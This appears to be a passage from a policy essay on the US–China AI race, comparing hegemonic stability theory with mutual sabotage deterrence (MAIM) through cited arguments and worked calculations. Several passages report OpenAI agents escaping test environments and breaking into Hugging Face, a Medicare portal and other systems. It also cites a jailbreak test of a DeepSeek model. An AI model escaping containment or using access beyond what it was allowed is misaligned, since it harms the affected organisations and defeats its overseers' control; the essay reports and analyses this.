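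The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (2026) raise a different doubt in an October essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that empires exhaust themselves more often than they fall to a challenger, and that the contest between the United States and China may depend on which country can afford it. A great power, they say, can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest payments, more than the roughly $874 billion it spent on defence. Their argument resembles Gilpin's account of decline, except that they expect AI to make the cycle of expansion and overstretch run much faster.

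Their best historical case is HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain launched in 1906. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending roughly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. A discovery that let labs train powerful models with far less compute could similarly weaken the American lead, because much of that lead consists of chips already bought.

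The point about debt is weaker. The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt does not crush a government that issues the currency it borrows in, and that the real constraint is labour and materials. Private investors also pay for most American AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. A loss of investor confidence could therefore hurt the American effort sooner than a budget crisis. China relies more on state banks and debt, so overstretch could slow both countries and leave the gap between them about the same.

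### Whether a lead buys caution

Aschenbrenner treats a lead as time that a country can use. He imagines that the United States might need to pause development for six months at a critical point to make sure it can control its AI. A two-year lead would leave it 18 months ahead afterwards, but a two-month lead would leave it four months behind, so he expects that in the second case it would not pause at all. Anthropic similarly argues that in a close race companies would release models sooner, with fewer safety checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. By Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, the present lead of several months would allow one six-month pause at most.

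Even with a lead over China, American labs have other reasons to hurry, because they are also racing each other. During the summer of 2026, while the United States was ahead, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Parrack reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. The company then paused training and cancelled a release, so a leader can slow down after an accident. But preventing the accident would have required caution earlier, when domestic competitors were close behind.

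*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps to deal with both kinds of competition. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants to slow the growth in capabilities while preserving the American lead, which would be impossible if the United States led only in models.

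Parrack suggests that the United States could run AI research below full speed but continue to deploy AI widely. If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, and China uses half of its unit for research, the United States can match that and keep 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times what China has left. Or it could use twice as much compute as China for research, extend its lead, and put much of the rest into safety and security. Slowing down might cause little delay overall, since accidents and failed training runs have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. The plan still depends on stopping theft, and on American companies accepting limits that would hold back the leader among them.

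### Whether a lead wins agreement on rules

Supporters of an American lead also expect it to make agreement with China easier. Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was clear and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He assumes that China would agree because it would have no better option.

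It is unclear why China would believe the promise. In Ikenberry's account, a hegemon keeps its word partly because it expects to decline and wants the rules to protect it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not expect to decline. China might still sign under duress, but its leaders would have strong reason to stop the United States from gaining the power to force them.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the American offer of help with civilian nuclear power to countries that promised not to build the bomb. The history only partly supports him. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, and the two superpowers drafted much of it together. American pressure did help stop allies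 such as South Korea and Taiwan from building weapons. A dominant state may thus be able to restrain its allies even when it cannot win over its main rival.

Keohane's work suggests another approach, in which rivals agree on narrow rules and build up ways to verify compliance. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, takes a similar view of AI, arguing that the two countries can cooperate without trust. An AI model that helped terrorists would threaten both countries wherever it came from. Singer rejects both the hope for a sweeping treaty and the belief that China will cooperate only when it is desperate.

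The United States and China would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, Axios (September 2026) reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". In November the presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in "The AI arms race has a new front". These talks began when American models were only months ahead, so starting them evidently did not require a lead of one or two years. But neither country is known to have given up anything it wanted, and an advocate of American strength could argue that China was interested in talks because of America's lead in compute.

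Aschenbrenner has a serious reply to Keohane: cooperation weakens if one side could win for good. In the repeated game from the previous section, where cheating paid 5 once and compliance paid 3 a round, a government had reason to comply if *d*, the weight on the next round, was at least 0.5. Now suppose that cheating also has a probability *p* of bringing permanent victory, worth 5 in every later round. The condition becomes:

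*d* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *p*))

If the chance of permanent victory is one in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the chance is one in two or higher, no government is patient enough to comply, because governments value any future round less than the present one.

That result assumes that winning the race benefits the winner. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025), arguing that a race to superintelligence would make war and loss of control over AI more likely, and that each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. If the risk of disaster cuts the value of racing from 5 to 2, a government that expects its rival to comply does better by complying too. Fear that the rival is racing can still start a race, so the two sides need ways to check on each other. They also need to agree that the danger is real, and Singer observes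 that the United States and China do not yet agree on the most serious risks.

### Whether the leader would serve common interests

The public-goods argument applies to some of the benefits of American leadership in AI and not to others.

| Benefit | Can the leader withhold it? | Can the leader supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents with American models | No | Yes |
| Limits on dangerous models worldwide | No | No |
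| Advanced chips | Yes | No |
| Access to the best American models | Yes | Yes |

Everyone would benefit if American AI caused fewer accidents, but a leading state has reason to invest in preventing them only to the extent that it benefits itself. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. A self-interested American government would give little weight to such harms abroad in deciding how strictly to regulate, and there would be more of these harms if American companies had a larger share of the market.

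Limits on dangerous models are a public good that fails if one capable country ignores them. In a banking panic, a leading country can lend enough to make up for countries that lend nothing, but it cannot make up for a foreign lab that releases a model able to help with biological weapons. Anthropic has reason to worry about such releases from China, where only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards. An American lead of 12 to 24 months would give governments that long to prepare before comparable Chinese models appeared, but the United States would still need China's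 agreement, or some way to compel it, to prevent their release.

Chips and models are not public goods, since their suppliers can refuse to sell them. The United States organises such refusals through export controls, which seems odd under a theory that expects hegemons to favour openness. The controls are easier to explain given Krasner's warning that a hegemon's competitors can use openness to learn how to catch up. During the Cold War, the United States similarly promoted trade among its allies while restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. This created an order that was open only to its members, and the combination of chip controls, AI exports and Pax Silica suggests another. Such an order fits the harsher version of hegemonic stability theory better than Kindleberger's.

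To countries other than the two rivals, such an order may look like a demand to take sides. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described an attempt to make them choose between American and Chinese AI, and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the winner would be whoever's technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) complains that these countries have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. They may still gain from cheap access to good models. But Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt point out that a supplier can reprice or cut off that access overnight, so countries that rely on it more have more to fear from a quarrel with Washington.

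Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to overwhelm other states would also let whoever controlled it overwhelm courts, legislatures and voters at home. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about dictators, who could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey. He concedes that anyone would find such power hard to resist, and hopes that the American constitution will contain it. Its checks and balances have worked partly because presidents need the cooperation of many people, and superintelligence would reduce that need. Much of the case for American dominance depends on the difference between a democratic and an authoritarian leading state. If the checks and balances failed, that difference could disappear after the United States won the race.

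Even a well-governed United States might dominate AI without leading other countries. To lead them, it would also need institutions that other governments consider worth joining. After the Cold War the United States had no military equal, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A lead in AI might give it much more power than it had then. But if it neglected alliances and institutions while pursuing that lead, it could have to rely mainly on force to get other states to accept its rules.

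## Deterrence by sabotage and where the two theories conflict

A rival that expects the United States to impose its rules by force has a reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this reasoning. If leading states know that rivals will sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI, none should dare to make one.

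### What triggers sabotage

A state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival may become strong enough to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the AI, which could then threaten other countries itself. Replying to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the danger of losing control would alarm even the rival's allies.

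The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubts that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage while the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close.

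*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM will emerge by default, whether or not any government adopts it as a policy. Governments would have a strong motive for sabotage, and they already have the means, because advanced AI depends on huge, conspicuous data centres and on labs with poor security. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments make MAIM more stable. They would tell one another which activities alarm them, start with mild interference and escalate in steps, develop ways to verify what the other side is doing, and build data centres away from cities. A reader can accept the prediction without the recommendation, since a government might expect sabotage and still prefer to prevent it.

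### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the two because in both cases a state holds back for fear of what its rival will do. But under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

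*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike pays only if the value of victory exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack. With *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and *π* = 0.5, victory must be worth more than 1,020. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to cut *π* to 0.1, victory must be worth more than 9,100. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore discourage anyone from attacking first.

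The loser of a race to superintelligence might have no such second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. Under MAIM, states would therefore carry out the threat before the race ends. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

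### A new way of balancing

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as "an effort to maintain some balance of power", so their argument draws on balance-of-power theory more explicitly than most arguments about AI. They also share Waltz's distrust of a powerful state's intentions, and write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

In Waltz's theory, states balance by arming themselves or finding allies, whereas under MAIM they stop a rival from becoming strong, which is closer to preventive war. Gilpin expected a declining hegemon to consider such a war against a rising challenger, but under MAIM a weaker state would use force against the leader.

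Sabotage could also get around the free riding that Wohlforth expected to weaken any coalition against a dominant state. If a single state can disable the leader's project, no coalition is necessary. The states that fear domination would then be what public goods theory calls a privileged group, if one of them gains enough from sabotage to act alone. The rest could free ride while that state faced the retaliation.

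Balancing is only part of the proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges the United States to compete hard in AI and to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. A government that followed all of this advice would try to stay at the front without seeming about to win. That could be difficult, since many of the investments in chips and research that keep a country at the front would also help it win.

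### Opposite predictions about a growing lead

Hegemonic stability theorists expect a growing lead to make order safer, because challengers lose hope of overturning the leader's rules. Proponents of MAIM expect it to bring an attack closer. Applied to the United States and China, the two theories suggest these predictions:

| Change | Hegemonic stability theory | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead widens | China becomes readier to accept American rules | China moves closer to sabotage |
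| The American lead shrinks | China contests the rules | China has less reason for sabotage |
| The United States protects its data centres | The lead becomes more secure | China has a reason to act before the work is finished |

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers makes the MAIM column more precise. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would subjugate it, *L* its loss if that happened, *s* the chance that sabotage works, and *C* the cost of retaliation. The rival attacks if:

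*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

With *L* = 100, *s* = 0.5 and *C* = 10, it attacks when *p* is above 0.2. A widening lead makes subjugation easier and so tends to raise *p*.

Suppose the leader's defences cut *s* to 0.1. Even a rival certain of subjugation would expect to save only 10 by attacking, no more than it would lose to retaliation, so it would not attack at any value of *p*. The leader is safe once the defences are complete, but the rival has a reason to act before they are finished.

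That reason can be strong even for a rival that thinks the leader is probably harmless. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the rival expects to learn the leader's true intentions within a year. Attacking now would gain it 5 on average (15 in avoided losses minus 10 in retaliation). Waiting would gain it 12 on average, because it could attack only if the leader proved hostile, which has a 30 percent chance, and would then gain 40. The rival would therefore wait. But if the defences will be ready within the year, waiting is worth nothing and the rival attacks now.

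The two theories may conflict only over some sizes of lead. A small lead gives the rival little to fear. An enormous one might let the leader block any sabotage, or retaliate so heavily that the rival would not risk it. Someone who wants a hegemon could therefore accept this reasoning and still favour an enormous lead. But to reach one, the United States would first have to pass through a stage in which China was both frightened and able to sabotage its projects, and nobody knows where that stage begins or ends. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for could fall within it.

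### Whether states would really attack

Both MAIM and Aschenbrenner's case for American dominance assume that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that nuclear states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the United States would gain less by winning the race and China would gain less by sabotaging it. A government might still attack if it wrongly believed its arsenal was at risk.

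Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policy makers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself explosively. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

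Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the probabilities of three steps in the argument. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The probability that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 percent.

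That figure is his estimate for the whole sequence. By his definitions, attacks that cause a six-month delay are more likely, at 42 percent, and in the remaining 17 percent the United States would refuse to back down. The sequence also omits the outcome that proponents of MAIM would prefer, in which China's threat alone persuades the United States not to race.

### What the critics say, and the replies

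MAIM requires governments to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can track chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policy makers said they were surprised. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, especially across many labs. And a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too, which gives governments another reason to resist observation.

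Poor information could easily cause a mistaken attack. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the leader is about to break away, and that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of such cases but also in 10 percent of harmless ones. A rival that sees the sign should put the chance of a breakaway at about 32 percent. If the rival equates a breakaway with subjugation, this exceeds the 20 percent threshold for attack in the earlier example, so it would attack even though about two in three such warnings are false.

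Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce it. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms in harmless cases from 10 percent to 1 percent, more than four in five warnings would be genuine. This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker defence of relying on MAIM before inspections exist, because a government with plans and forces ready for sabotage may act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have investigated.

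Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to attack. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Delaney adds that a leading state could expand its projects in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as a threshold, but deny that deterrence needs a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test exactly how destructive it would have to be. If verbal warnings failed, early and limited sabotage would show the leader that it had gone too far.

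The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because nobody brings down a power grid in the ordinary course of business. Companies automate AI research to save time and money, and could gradually cross a vague threshold without intending to provoke anyone. Rendall and colleagues think the growing role of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. A threshold at full autonomy would be clearer, but it might come too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

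The RAND critics also argue that the threat is not credible, because neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They consider it dangerous as well, because if both governments prepared to carry it out, each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would escalate gradually, and that a bid for total dominance is more aggressive than sabotage meant to stop it. Gradual escalation gives both sides time to negotiate, but only while the milder steps work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became highly resistant to sabotage, only the threat of military attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

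Finally, the threat may not deter. The RAND critics ask why a state would stop its programme when the most it would lose to successful sabotage is that same programme. If winning is worth 100 to the leader and sabotage works half the time, racing is worth 50 on average and stopping is worth nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined leader, because protecting the project would slow it down and reveal the leader's intentions. Delaney suggests that the leader has another reason to stop, because a China worried enough to attack would probably limit its own AI in return for American restraint. A leader that valued this mutual slowdown at 60 would prefer it to racing. MAIM may therefore work better as a means of enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

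### Whether a leader can reassure its rivals

Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could earn that trust. They want it to convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. This would lower *p* in the sabotage calculation without requiring the United States to give up its lead.

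Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. Restraint by today's United States is weak evidence of how it would behave with vastly more power, and its leaders or their aims may change. Gestures that require a large sacrifice solve neither problem. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 units to any American government, and that an aggressive one also expects to gain 100 from dominance. To make a gesture that prevented the war, the restrained government would give up as much as 20, but the aggressive one would give up as much as 120. The aggressive government would therefore match any gesture the restrained one was willing to make, and China could not tell them apart.

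A penalty for breaking the promise could work if it were larger than the 100 the aggressive government hoped to gain. Damage to its reputation would probably not be enough, because a dominant state would depend less on what others thought of it. Patell and Guest therefore consider putting many American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the hosts could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest concede that this is far from current policy, and that a United States with superintelligence might take the chips back by force.

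The strongest assurance would make it impossible for the United States to use its AI to subjugate others. For example, developers could train American systems to refuse to help with this. But current training methods do not make refusals reliable. China would also need proof that no secret system existed, and that a system trained this way would not help build a successor without the same restriction.

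The task is easier if China is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain one, or that the United States would use it to subjugate China. If China puts the chance of each at 70 percent, given the ones before it, *p* is about 0.34 and China attacks in the earlier example. Lowering only the last probability to 40 percent brings *p* just below 0.2. Modest measures, such as stronger congressional control over first strikes, might then be enough, although they would not reassure a government already convinced of American hostility.

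Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its AI infrastructure and society more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

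Mazarr would protect data centres from attack, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against hardening them in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. The disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no state gets a sudden chance to dominate. In that case *p* stays low, and a rival has little reason to attack before the defences are ready. If one country could gain a large lead quickly, the same defences might provoke an attack.

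*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie 2025) distinguishes two promises that a leading state might make. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, for example by limiting the compute used for training. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state pull further ahead but forbid it to threaten other states' independence, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The sovereignty guarantee resembles a promise of benevolent hegemony, although the paper does not present it that way.

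A tamper-resistant processor attached to AI chips could verify how owners used the chips or enforce agreed rules. One version would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI compute. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive form of MAIM, since lagging states could use this power to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

Some balance-of-power guarantees are relatively feasible to implement, but they require the leader to give up much of its advantage. Limits on compute would also leave the leader free to improve its algorithms. A sovereignty guarantee would require the leader to give up less but would be much harder to verify, because a new technology from almost any field might weaken a nuclear deterrent. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor the leader's entire research system.

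Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees and lagging states to prefer a guaranteed balance. A lagging state that accepted a sovereignty guarantee might later discover a threat that the negotiators had not foreseen, and by then it would be too weak to demand new terms. It therefore has reason to insist on a balance while it still has bargaining power.
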